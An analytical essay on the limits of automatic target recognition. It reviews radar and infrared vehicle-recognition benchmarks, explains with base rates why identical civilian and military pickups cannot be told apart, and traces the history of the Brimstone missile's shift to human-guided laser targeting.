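| **Background only** | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| **Vehicle only** | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| **Random guessing** | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the black square hid the central 96 by 96 pixels of a 128-pixel image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the hidden vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% when the square was 64 pixels wide. The clues to the vehicle's identity are therefore spread throughout the background, not limited to traces of the vehicle at the edge of the square.

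Networks learn whatever separates the classes in their training images. If the tank stood on one patch of ground and the truck on another, a network can identify each vehicle by the texture of the grass, and this still works in the test because the test images show the same ground. Researchers have known about this problem in MSTAR since 2004, and Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list it among the collection's major flaws. The collection details that might fully explain it aren't public, but part of the reason may be that the images came from two bases. In the selection used in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026), three armored carriers came from Redstone Arsenal in 1995 and everything else from Eglin Air Force Base in 1996. The ground alone could separate those three from the rest, but telling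 apart two vehicles at the same base would require finer differences.

On ATRNet-STAR, the network scored 63.3% with the vehicle covered by a black square, even though the collection's several scenes should make the ground less useful as a clue. The random split is probably the reason. The radar recorded each vehicle repeatedly, from neighboring directions and with differently oriented radio waves, and a random split puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. The network can then recognize the parking spot. Because vehicles in this collection aren't always centered, Shaya also checked whether the position of the square could identify the vehicle. A network that saw only the square's outline scored 5.2%, so position explains very little of the result.

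The 98.5% accuracy for the vehicle alone on MSTAR shows that the vehicle's own echo contains enough information to tell vehicles apart, but not that an ordinary network relies on it. The network that scored 98.5% had little else to learn from, whereas one trained on whole images can also use the ground. In an earlier experiment that Shaya cites, Belloni and colleagues took a network trained on whole MSTAR images and removed the background only at test time. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, nearly as low as when they hid the vehicle instead (27%). Some of that drop may have occurred because the altered images looked unlike the training images, but such a large drop would be unlikely if the network had mostly learned to recognize the vehicles.

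Shaya found that SARATR-X relied on the background more than ConvNeXt did, despite having more radar training. SARATR-X is a foundation model, which means it was first trained on a large general collection, about 180,000 radar images, and then adapted to a particular task. With the vehicle removed, it scored 5.9 points higher than ConvNeXt on MSTAR and 4.2 points higher on ATRNet-STAR, while the two were nearly equal on whole images. Shaya guesses, but didn't test, that SARATR-X may have become good at terrain because it learned by filling in hidden parts of radar images.

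### On unfamiliar ground

A drone in wartime will often fly over ground that appears in no training image. Shaya imitated this with an official ATRNet-STAR test in which the network trains on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then has to recognize the same 40 vehicle models in a city, at a factory and among trees. The network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% on images from the new ones.

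Hiding the background raised the score on the three new scenes to 30.8%, with a gain in each, so the background had been hurting recognition there. If the model learned during training to associate a certain roughness of sand with a certain truck, a similar texture in a factory yard leads it to choose the wrong vehicle.

But the misleading background explains only a small part of the drop. Even with it hidden, accuracy fell from 94.7% on the training scenes to 30.8%. The vehicle's own radar signature changes too. Liu and colleagues describe how buildings and roadside trees can block the radar beam or cast a shadow over the vehicle, and how echoes from nearby trees can overlap it in the image. Shaya's "vehicle only" pictures also include ground. A typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45 pixels, but the visible square was 80 by 80, so more than two-thirds of the visible area was still background,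 and a tighter outline might have helped.

The best published result on this test comes from a network that Li and colleagues designed to separate a vehicle from its surroundings. It identifies 33.6% of the vehicles correctly.

The task is to name one of 40 vehicle models, so a network that mistakes one small hatchback for another is marked wrong, even though the error wouldn't matter for choosing targets. ATRNet-STAR contains no military vehicles, so its scores don't measure how often a network would mistake a bus for an armored carrier. They do show that accuracy measured in one place is a poor guide to accuracy in another.

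### From unfamiliar angles

Shaya's second experiment varied only the depression angle. Every network trained on 230 images of each vehicle model. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89% on new images from that angle. Accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees away from the nearest training angle, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

A vehicle's radar image changes with the angle at which the radar looks down, which makes this loss less surprising. A pickup 1.8 meters high casts a radar shadow about 6.7 meters long at 15 degrees, but only about 1 meter long at 60 degrees. High points on the vehicle also shift toward the radar in the image, an effect called layover, because they are closer to the antenna than the ground beneath them. Layover moves the pickup's roof by about half a meter at 15 degrees and about 3 meters at 60. Shaya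 thinks that changes in shadow, layover and the strongest reflecting points probably explain the loss, but did not test this. Layover grows fastest at steep angles, which fits the finding that 60 degrees was the hardest angle for networks trained at other angles, none of which scored above 41.6% there.

Adding training angles didn't help when the total number of images stayed the same. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0% when tested at 45 degrees. One that divided its images between 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9%, because half of them came from 15 degrees, a less useful angle. A military program that could collect many more images at every angle might get a better result. Shaya's experiment doesn't show whether it would, or what happens when the gap between training and test angles is smaller than 15 degrees.

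### Gaps in the library

Real systems compare what their sensors record with a reference library, which will usually be more complete for some vehicles than for others. For the third experiment, Shaya gave the network images of 30 vehicle models at the test angle and images of the other 10 only from a different angle.

With a 45-degree gap between the two angles, the network recognized 9.0% of the images of those ten models, down from 22.4% when none of the 40 models had training images at the test angle. Adding images of the other 30 models at that angle had made the network worse at recognizing these ten. It mislabeled 89.5% of their images as one of those 30 models, which accounts for nearly all its errors. The effect was smaller at a 30-degree gap, where accuracy fell from 41.0% to 28.7%, and slight at 15 degrees.

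Shaya's explanation is that the network uses the angle itself as a clue. Every steep view in training showed one of the 30 models, so the network would learn to associate steep views with those models. A user would have trouble noticing the problem, because the network did fairly well on the library vehicles at the same angle.

A library might hold steep views of thirty military vehicles but only shallow views of a common farm truck. If the same thing happened there, a farm truck seen from high up would tend to be identified as a military vehicle. This is an extrapolation, because Shaya tested only civilian models, but armed forces have good reason to collect more images of enemy armor than of farm trucks.

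Shaya calls these mistakes "confident", but the published results record only which name the network chose, not its scores, and the network had no "unknown" label. A cutoff on the score might have caught some of the errors. A system could also pass a case to an analyst whenever the library lacks views of a candidate from a similar angle, since the aircraft's viewing angle is known at the time.

The study has other limits. It used only the strength of the radar echo and discarded the phase, which Liu and colleagues found can help separate vehicles from clutter in new scenes. It tested two main networks, each with one training recipe, and the library experiment covered three pairs of angles. Shaya also capped the training data in the masking tests on familiar ATRNet-STAR scenes, which is why ConvNeXt scored 90.8% there, compared with 96.0% in Liu and colleagues' own tests. The background results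 are the best supported, since they held in every run and agree with two decades of work on MSTAR.

### Tanks and bulldozers

MSTAR includes a bulldozer and a truck, so it gives some idea of how networks confuse weapons with working vehicles. In *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 97.75% overall accuracy with a small vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The network labeled some T-72 tanks as D7 bulldozers, which the researchers suggest is because both look rectangular. Both are also compact, tracked metal vehicles, seen from above at a resolution of one foot.

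The network recognized more than 98% of the T-72 images correctly, so it rarely mistook a tank for a bulldozer. That mistake is less dangerous than the reverse, because a weapon that made it would hold its fire. The network recognized every bulldozer correctly.

The network did worse on the ZIL-131, a general-purpose truck, misidentifying about one in ten images of it. Eight of the nine other labels are for combat vehicles, so when the network gets a truck wrong, it will nearly always label it as something that looks like a target. That partly reflects which vehicles are in the collection. A network also trained on vans, tractors and buses could mistake the truck for one of those instead.

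Zhao and colleagues' explanations all concern shape (rectangular hulls, round turrets, gun barrels). They are plausible, but the researchers did not test the network with the background removed. Given Shaya's results, the network might also confuse two vehicles because the ground around them looks alike.

### Infrared cameras and language models

The DSIAC collection, filmed by an American army laboratory, is more directly relevant because it shows a pickup and an SUV alongside tanks, armored carriers and artillery. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* dates the collection to 2006. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the collection's infrared films of four vehicles: a T-72, an armored vehicle, the SUV and the pickup. They measured mean average precision, a score that rises when the detector finds and correctly names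 more of the vehicles and falls when it makes more false reports.

The detector scored 99.6% at the distances used in training, from 1 to 2.5 kilometers, but 37.7% at 3 kilometers, where the vehicles covered fewer pixels and the clutter around them had changed. The high score may also be partly due to overlap between the training and test pictures. The films run at 30 frames a second, and the researchers appear to have divided frames from the same films between training and testing, so many test pictures would have had a nearly identical picture in the training set.

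The detector did worst on the pickup, scoring 16.3% at 3 kilometers against 62.2% for the tank. Safdar and colleagues think this is because a tank is larger and gives off more heat. Only about 28% of the detector's "pickup" reports were correct, and it found about 44% of the pickups. About 70% of its "tank" reports were correct. The other 30% could have been other vehicles or patches of desert, and the difference would matter a great deal for a weapon that attacks tanks.

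The newest approach uses vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. Ramirez and colleagues adapted one to MSTAR and reported 98% accuracy in identifying vehicles and their qualities. They warn that the two collection sites may have skewed the results, and nobody can say by how much without a background-only test. Older and much smaller networks do at least as well on MSTAR.

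A test on ordinary photographs is more relevant to the two pickups. *Front-to-Back* (Mots'oehli and Babeli, 2026) uses 500 cases from South African roads in which a vehicle leaves a front camera's view and reappears behind. Given the front view, a model must pick the same vehicle from at least three candidates seen from the rear. The best of seven vision-language models, none specially trained for the task, chose correctly 76.6% of the time. A simpler system that only compares images for similarity scored 74.0%, too small a gap to count as a real difference. The 25 human participants were substantially more reliable.

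A tracker that loses the fighters' pickup under a bridge has a similar task, but it also has many frames and the truck's known speed and direction, so the number doesn't apply directly. The models are also improving fast, and one trained for this job would probably do better.

### What armed forces have reported

Militaries publish little about the accuracy of their own tools, and the best-known figures are now several years old.

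In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program for recognizing surface-to-surface missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well at first, on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data.

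The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from the account which change caused the fall. A fall of that size would fit Shaya's results for large angle gaps. Simpson's account also includes a case in which the system's confidence was badly wrong, which Shaya's library experiment does not. Defense One adds that a force may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other viewpoints, and it can't send out a car to photograph Chinese missile launchers the way a driverless-car company photographs pedestrians.

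When special operations troops in Somalia first tried Project Maven, the American image-recognition program, they found the software useless and disconnected it (Kraus 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson). They later got some use out of it. During one raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

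The most quoted figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Nordot's summary, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or only 30% in snow. Air Force Times gives the same overall percentages but for "objects" in general, and attributes the low figure to bad weather or poor visibility, so it isn't clear exactly what the test measured. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of the report, adds that Maven's training images came largely from deserts. If so, one would expect Maven to do worse on unfamiliar ground such as snow.

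None of these retellings gives a false-alarm rate, so we can learn little from them about the risk to civilian vehicles. A comparison on tanks also leaves out the military vehicles that are harder to tell from civilian ones, since tanks are among the most distinctive.

Maven has changed since then, so the 60% figure shouldn't be taken as its accuracy today. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do* reports that the performance of Maven's main software platform has "improved dramatically" since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. But that assessment measured how few people a targeting cell needed, and found that about 20 could match a cell that once had more than 2,000. CSIS gives no new figure for how often the software identifies objects correctly, and a faster targeting cell can also act on wrong labels sooner.

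In a 2026 interview with Military Times, carried by Air Force Times, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, roughly estimated that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, where vehicles are out in the open. The company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. His estimate is one manufacturer's impression rather than a test result, but it suggests that camouflage is a problem, and public benchmarks mostly leave it out. The vehicles in ATRNet-STAR, for example, stood a set distance apart without camouflage nets.

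### What the labels leave out

All these tests compare the software's answer with a label that gives the type of vehicle in the image. MSTAR's labels give the model, such as T-72 or ZIL-131. *FDCT* (2025) lists the classes in the DSIAC and FLIR infrared collections, which include "pickup" alongside tanks and armored carriers. None of the collections described here records what a vehicle was being used for.

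In ATRNet-STAR, Liu and colleagues sort vehicles partly by "purpose", meaning what the manufacturer designed the vehicle to do, such as carrying passengers or cargo. They class the pickup as a truck because it does both. Purpose in the legal sense depends on the enemy's plans, so a pickup's legal purpose can change overnight without changing its ATRNet-STAR class.

Longer descriptions don't solve this either. Ramirez and colleagues trained their model to produce captions, but the caption for every ZIL-131 is "a wheeled general-purpose truck", which would be correct whether the truck was loaded with shells or potatoes.

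To test whether machines can recognize how a vehicle is being used, researchers would need images of vehicles of the same model on the same roads, some in military service and some not, with a reliable record of which were which. Existing labels don't provide that record. Safdar and colleagues' table, for example, counts the pickup in the DSIAC films as a civilian vehicle, although it was being driven for an army laboratory.

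## Why can no sensor separate two identical trucks?

Suppose that a district has 1,000 pickups of the same model. Fighters are using 20 of them, and farmers, builders and families drive the other 980. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the 20 are lawful targets and the 980 are civilian objects. If a drone photographs one of the pickups, what is the chance that the truck is one of the 20?

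Before anyone looks at the picture, the chance that the truck is a lawful target is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. This is the base rate, the share of such objects in an area that are lawful targets. The picture can change that chance only if the fighters' trucks produce such pictures more or less often than the other trucks do.

### What the picture adds

Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, applies it to a hidden state and an observation. Here the hidden state is the truck's current use, and the observation is the sensor data. With only two possible states, the rule is simplest in odds:

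*odds after looking = odds before looking × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the data appear with lawful targets than with civilian objects. Before the sensor data are considered, the odds that a truck is a lawful target are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. If fighters' trucks produced a certain picture five times as often as civilian trucks did, the odds would rise to 5 to 49, a probability of about 9%. If both groups produce it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 2%.

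Better software can't separate the trucks. A program gives the same output for the same data, so if each picture is equally common among military and civilian trucks, each output is too. Adding a radar or an infrared camera doesn't help either if the combined data from all the sensors looks the same for both.

Recognizing the model is still useful. Suppose the district has 10,000 vehicles of all kinds, and the fighters use only this model of pickup. A vehicle chosen at random then has a 0.2% chance of being one of theirs. If the software correctly identifies the vehicle as this model, the chance rises to 2%, but identifying the model can't raise it further.

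The 2% also depends on the district. On a road that most civilians have fled, the base rate might be 90%, and an identical picture would leave the probability at 90%.

### Accurate and useless

Software that labels all 1,000 pickups "civilian" is right 980 times. Its accuracy is 98%, and it finds none of the fighters' trucks. Other rules for choosing which trucks to report give the following results on average, if the choice depends only on the image:

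| Share of pickups reported | Fighters' trucks reported (of 20) | Civilian trucks reported (of 980) | Accuracy | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0 | 98% | no reports |
| **10%** | 2 | 98 | 88.4% | 2% |
| **80%** | 16 | 784 | 21.2% | 2% |
| **All** | 20 | 980 | 2% | 2% |

A system that never reports anything has the highest accuracy. The last column is more informative. It shows that 2% of the reports are correct however many trucks the software reports, the same share as if it picked trucks at random.

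Doctors have the same trouble with accuracy when a disease is rare. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, describe a competition to find early cancerous changes in images of the esophagus. One team reported 97.25% accuracy on its own validation images. Only about 5% of those images showed disease, so a program that labeled every image healthy would have scored about 95%. The team's program found about two-thirds of the diseased images.

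Another team set its software to catch 90% of the disease, at a base rate of about 1%. Only about 1% of its alarms were correct, so an alarm at that setting barely changed the probability of disease. The software did rank diseased images above healthy ones fairly often, and diseased tissue does look different from healthy tissue, so there is room for improvement. There is no such room with identical trucks, because a sensor has no difference to detect.

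### More data or different data

A larger training set would remove only part of the uncertainty. A system trained on 50 labeled pictures of pickups, 3 of them in use by fighters, might put the chance that any given pickup is in use by fighters at 6%. If the true rate is 2%, training on 50,000 representative pictures would bring the estimate very close to it, but the system still could not tell which trucks the fighters were using.

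Statisticians call uncertainty that more training data can reduce "epistemic" and uncertainty that remains "aleatoric". *JUCAL* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as what would be left for someone who knew the true probabilities perfectly. Shown a picture of one of our pickups, this person could do no better than answer "2%".

"Irreducible" is a slightly misleading word because the uncertainty is irreducible only with the same measurements. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example in which two classes overlap when a system measures only one feature. Measuring a second feature can separate the classes, although the system then needs more data to learn to use it. Similarly, a camera that records only the roof of a truck leaves uncertainty that a soldier could remove by opening the door.

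Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that the usual division of uncertainty into two parts misses this case, and adds a third category for uncertainty that only a different kind of data can remove. The proof uses a hidden coin. Every observation in the training set is a separate coin flip, independent of the hidden one, so even a million observations reveal nothing about it. A single observation from another source shows the hidden coin directly.

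Our pickup fits this pattern well if the hidden coin stands for how the truck is used. Pictures of roofs are the wrong kind of data, no matter how many we collect. This affects how a military program should spend its money, because when a system reports only "uncertain," its owners can't tell whether to buy more images or look for another source of information.

A common way to measure a system's uncertainty is to train several networks and see how much they disagree. Young tested this on a noisier version of the coin problem, with groups of eight small networks. The true uncertainty about the hidden coin stayed at about 0.37 on Young's scale, but the networks' disagreement fell from 0.23 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because they had all learned to give the same hedged answer. Eight good networks shown the pickup would likewise all output 2%, and their agreement would not mean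 that they could determine what the truck was doing.

### Calibration and unfamiliar objects

Two other common remedies for unreliable software also fail here, though both are worth having for other reasons.

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. For example, about 30% of the trucks it gives a 30% chance of being targets should turn out to be targets. Calibration would correct a program that gives a 90% chance and is right a quarter of the time. But Simeone points out that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated by always giving the base rate, whatever it observes. A program that gives a 2% chance for every pickup does this. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that known measures of calibration error can even score a constant base-rate answer better than a predictor that reports the true probability in each case.

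A good calibration score is no evidence that a system can tell the trucks apart. A calibrated estimate of 2% is still much better than a false 90%, because the person in charge at least knows from it that the picture has not settled whether the truck is military.

The other remedy is a detector for unfamiliar objects, which should raise an alarm when the sensor picks up something absent from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that popular detectors check whether an input has unusual features or leaves the classifier unsure of its label, and that neither is the same as being unfamiliar. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to pick out pictures of dogs by the distance between features. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, because the training had not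 required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar objects would not flag the fighters' pickup, because the training set contains thousands of trucks of the same model. It might correctly flag a farmer's harmless home-built trailer as unusual and correctly pass the fighters' truck as ordinary.

A detector that flags uncertain classifications does a little better if half the pickups in the training set were military. The classifier would then give every pickup a 50% score, and the detector would flag them all as ambiguous. That could be a useful reason to hold fire, but it would not help to tell military pickups from civilian ones. If 95% of the training pickups were military, the classifier would give every pickup a 95% score and label it military, and the detector would flag none of them.

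### A base rate from somewhere else

Suppose engineers train a classifier on footage from a front line that civilians have left. The footage shows 1,000 pickups of the same model. Fighters were using 800 of them, and nothing in the images distinguishes those from the other 200. The classifier learns to assign each pickup an 80% probability of being military, which is the best possible estimate on that front line.

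The army then moves the system to our district, where 2% of the trucks are military. The pictures are the same, so the classifier still gives each truck an 80% chance of being military, which was the base rate in its previous location. If it reports every truck that scores above 50%, it will report all 1,000, and 980 of those reports will be wrong even though nothing has malfunctioned.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) starts from a formula in which a classifier's output for a class combines how often that class produces such an image with how common the class was in the training data. When the class becomes more or less common, the old output is wrong. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in which even the best possible rule, perfectly calibrated where it was trained, needs a correction once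 the proportions change.

The correction is easy if someone knows the new base rate. For our pickup, replacing the training odds of 4 to 1 with the local odds of 1 to 49 lowers the estimate from 80% to 2%. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that such a correction may matter little when the classes are well separated. A tank, for example, is recognizable whether tanks are common or rare. But when two trucks are identical, the estimate depends entirely on the base rate.

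Training sets with too many military vehicles are probably hard to avoid. Engineers often add extra examples of a rare class because a network trained on only 20 targets among 1,000 vehicles may fail to recognize them. Medical researchers do this too. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image tasks and found problems when the share of disease changed between development and use. These included poorly calibrated scores, poor decisions and performance figures that no longer applied.

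Someone also has to find out the local base rate. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate it from the new, unlabeled images by comparing their mix with what each class usually produces. That can't work for identical trucks, because the mix would look the same whether fighters were using 20 of the pickups or 800. The figure has to come from people who know the district, and they may be guessing.

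### How many civilian vehicles?

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, gives a formula that turns these percentages into numbers of vehicles. Jacques, then at the U.S. Air Force Institute of Technology, was studying munitions that search an area and attack whatever their software recognizes as a target. A "false target" in this model is anything similar enough, for instance in size or shape, to fool the software. The expected number of false reports is:

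*look-alikes per square kilometer × area searched × chance that the software reports each one as a target*

An area of 50 square kilometers with 2 civilian look-alikes per square kilometer has 100 in all. If they differ visibly from the real target and the software mistakes 5% of them for it, it will make 5 false reports on average. If they are identical to a target that the software reports 80% of the time, it will make 80 false reports on average. Two trucks used by fighters in the same area would add an average of 1.6 correct reports, so about 2% of all reports would be correct, the same as the fighters' share of the trucks.

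Jacques counts what the software would report if it searched the whole area without attacking, but a munition with one warhead attacks the first object it reports. At 1.6 false reports per square kilometer, the chance of a false report within the first square kilometer is about 80% if the look-alikes are scattered at random, as Jacques assumes.

A few identical vehicles can also account for much of the danger. Suppose only 5 of the 100 civilian vehicles are the fighters' model, and the other 95 differ enough that the software falsely reports only 5% of them. On average, the 5 identical trucks produce 4 false reports, and the other 95 vehicles produce fewer than 5.

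A weapon's false-report rate depends on where it is used, because the density of objects that resemble its target varies by place. Jacques contrasts searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert with searching for a command van around a highway intersection, where false reports would be far more common. A test on an empty range could therefore make a weapon look much safer for civilians than it would be on a busy road.

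A second look offers limited protection against mistakes. In one of Jacques's examples, a munition has a 10% chance of mistaking an unknown civilian object for a target. If one munition makes that mistake, the chance that a second will make it on the same object rises to 14.5%, because an object that has fooled the software once is more likely to be of a kind that easily fools it. When the trucks are identical, a second look can't separate the fighters' trucks from the families' even if the two looks are independent. Two systems that each report 80% of the trucks would both report 64% of the fighters' trucks and 64% of the families'.

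The 5% figure may be optimistic even for vehicles that do differ. *Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005), the report of a U.S. Air Force advisory board, gives results from independent tests of radar recognition software on 12 kinds of target and 15 kinds of other vehicle. When set to detect 90% of the targets, the software misidentified half of all non-target objects as targets, and 90% of non-target vehicles of similar size. If those rates are comparable, the likelihood ratio of a "target" report for such a vehicle was about 1.

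The board warned against using such software autonomously near civilians, and complained that most testing did not measure how well it rejected non-targets. The figures are more than twenty years old, and newer software may do much better. The board recommended training the software on more examples of non-target vehicles, which makes sense where the vehicles differ. It would not help with identical trucks, because pictures of the civilian truck would show the same roof as pictures of the military one.

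### Are any two trucks really identical?

One objection is that no two trucks are the same in every respect. One might sit lower on its springs, have an extra antenna or have a hotter engine. On this view, the ratio would never be exactly 1 with a good enough sensor.

This argument applies only to trucks that the available sensors can't distinguish. But even when sensors can tell two trucks apart, that doesn't establish which one carries fighters. *Learning a Repression Network for Precise Vehicle Search* (2017) uses scratches, decorations and custom paint to find one particular vehicle among many of the same model. A scratch can show that this is the truck the drone saw yesterday, but that helps establish the truck's use only if someone already knows who was using it and that they still are.

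As the test on South African roads showed, even finding the same vehicle again is hard for software that has only images. *Vision-based Vehicle Re-identification in Bridge Scenario using Flock Similarity* (2024) points out that different vehicles can look almost the same because there are a limited number of models and colors. In *Improving Vehicle Re-Identification using CNN Latent Spaces* (2019), a network failed to separate two similar yellow trucks, one carrying rocks and the other sand. The difference was visible in the images, so a network that examined smaller details might have succeeded. For cars of the same model and color, the researchers thought other information was also needed, such as the time, the place or the license plate.

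A heavily loaded truck differs physically from a lightly loaded one. *Automating Traffic Monitoring with SHM Sensor Networks via Vision-Supervised Deep Learning* (2025) cites several methods for estimating a vehicle's weight with cameras, including work that measures how far its tires deform. A drone several kilometers away may not be able to see that deformation, and even if it could, half a ton of ammunition presses as hard on the tires as half a ton of cement. If the fighters' pickups were twice as likely as the others to be heavily loaded, seeing a heavy load would raise the probability that a pickup is theirs from 2% to about 4%.

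Heat and sound have similar limits. A warm engine shows that a truck has been driven recently, but not whether it is military or civilian. RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* describes ground sensors that could pick out the frequencies of an engine's sound and compare them with a database. Such sensors might well distinguish a tank from a pickup, but two pickups with the same engine should sound much alike.

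An antenna could be a better clue, depending on how many civilians have one. Suppose all 20 of the fighters' trucks carry a tall radio antenna. If 20 of the 980 civilian trucks carry one too, perhaps because they belong to aid workers or a taxi company, a truck with an antenna has a 50% chance of being civilian. Even that 50% requires antennas to be 49 times as common among the fighters' trucks as among civilian trucks. To check this, someone would have to count both groups in that district, and the count would be out of date once the fighters took their antennas down.

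Dougherty's report, which lists pickup trucks among high-value targets, notes that the enemy determines which variants of a target the sensors will meet, how worn or damaged those targets are, and what camouflage they carry. A network that learned to recognize fighters' trucks by a flag or brown paint could fail within a day, because the fighters can remove the flag or repaint the trucks.

The most stable differences are those that the military use requires, such as a machine-gun mount or rocket-launching rails. Fighters can cover this equipment for a while, but they can't remove it without giving up the weapon. The equipment is good evidence as long as civilian trucks don't carry similar-looking pipes or drilling gear. But a pickup taking four men to the front needs only the equipment that a family's pickup already has.

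## What happens to self-guided weapons when the enemy drives civilian vehicles?

Cold War weapon designers could mostly avoid the problem of identical military and civilian trucks. NATO expected to face thousands of Soviet tanks and armored carriers, which civilians don't drive, so a missile that could recognize armor would nearly always hit a military objective. Britain developed such a missile, Brimstone, but by the time it entered service in 2005, British aircraft were fighting insurgents who traveled in pickups.

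### A missile for tank columns

The Brimstone missile began with a Royal Air Force (RAF) requirement in the early 1980s. According to the British defense website Think Defence, planners expected Soviet-led forces to greatly outnumber NATO's in a war, with no time for Britain to train new crews or build new aircraft. Each crew would have to fly repeatedly, so the RAF wanted a missile that crews could fire from a distance and leave to find its own target. The government canceled the project in 1990, revived it after the 1991 Gulf War and awarded the contract in 1996, five years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

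Mulholland (2006), the weapons leader of an RAF squadron, described the missile to an industry audience in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*. Each missile receives a target position and the points at which to start searching, stop searching and destroy itself. During the search, its radar sweeps the ground and its software detects and classifies objects. Crews can fire several missiles at a column so that each attacks a different vehicle, or spread up to 12 over an area. The targets he lists are tanks, armored personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and air defense units.

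According to an RAF description quoted in *Defining the Scope of Autonomy* (Marsh, 2014), the Brimstone missile compares each radar return with a known target signature. It rejects returns that don't match, "such as cars, buses, buildings", and keeps searching. Brimstone therefore has two safeguards for civilians: its target profile and its search area, which lets people keep the missile away from places where they expect civilian traffic.

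The missile hit armor reliably in trials. Mulholland reports 21 hits from 22 firings in 2005, and Think Defence reports 30 out of 31 for tests in California that October, against tanks, self-propelled guns and armored carriers. Neither account mentions buses or farm trucks in the search area, so we can infer little from the trials about how reliably the missile would have avoided hitting them.

### Why Afghanistan needed a person in the loop

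The RAF did not use the new missile in its self-guided role in Afghanistan. The usual explanation comes from a 2012 article by Defense Media Network, an American publisher. It attributes this to the rules of engagement, which tell forces when they may fire and are often stricter than the law. According to the article, the rules required a person to watch the engagement until impact because a school bus full of children and a pickup full of insurgents look much the same on radar.

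This and the RAF's statement that the missile rejects buses can both be true. A seeker looking for tanks should reject both the bus and the pickup, which would spare the children but make the missile useless against the insurgents, who had no tanks. If engineers widened the profile to include pickups so that the missile could attack the insurgents, it might attack the bus too, so no profile would have made it both useful and safe on an Afghan road.

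Official sources give less detail. FlightGlobal (2008) reported the first public confirmation of a new seeker, from the head of the RAF, Sir Glenn Torpy, who said it would "provide more capability against the targets we're up against at the moment". The Ministry of Defence said the work would make existing weapons more suitable for their environment, but declined to give details. FlightGlobal itself, rather than the officials, wrote that a person in the loop would reduce the risk of targeting errors and collateral damage. Defense Media Network cites no official document for its account of the rules, and Marsh's account relies on that article, so the two are not independent. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2017), the manufacturer's data sheet, supports the general point by listing operator-in-the-loop control as a way "to meet restrictive rules of engagement".

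The UK Ministry of Defence came closest to explaining its reasoning in *JDN 2/11* (2011), a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft that it has since withdrawn and replaced. The note says that some autonomous operation was probably already achievable where targets are easy to distinguish and there is little clutter, and that data from Brimstone would be relevant. It adds that this would be of little help in crowded cities and coastal areas. For example, it describes a tank in an uncluttered setting as simple to recognize and a particular vehicle in a queue of traffic as difficult. The note doesn't discuss the Afghan rules, but the distinction fits the decision to add a human operator.

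The missile was probably upgraded for reasons besides caution about civilians. Think Defence says that British aircraft in Iraq and Afghanistan also lacked a small guided weapon for buildings and other unarmored targets. A missile that homed only on armor could not be used against such targets. One of the first airmen to fly with the upgraded version welcomed being able to engage "any likely target, including personnel, buildings and particularly, fast-moving vehicles".

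### What the laser changed

The manufacturer suggested a laser-guided version in 2000, but the ministry did not take it up until 2007, when it signed a contract under an urgent procurement procedure. (Army Technology dates the urgent request to May 2008, but Think Defence and CSIS both date it to 2007.) The upgraded missile, Dual Mode Brimstone, entered service in December 2008 and let a person choose the target again. In a 2010 answer to Parliament, which Think Defence quotes, a minister put the upgrade's development cost at about £10 million, compared with £370 million for the original missile.

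Someone in the aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and the missile flies toward the reflected light. The missile no longer has to identify the kind of object it is approaching. Whoever aims the laser has to use the video and anything else they know about the pickup to decide whether it is a lawful target.

The original missile already had what CSIS calls a direct mode, in which the pilot chose the target with the aircraft's sighting system before launch, but nobody could change the missile's course after launch. With laser guidance, the crew can in principle move the laser spot away from the truck during the flight if a child comes into view. This helps them meet the legal duty to suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

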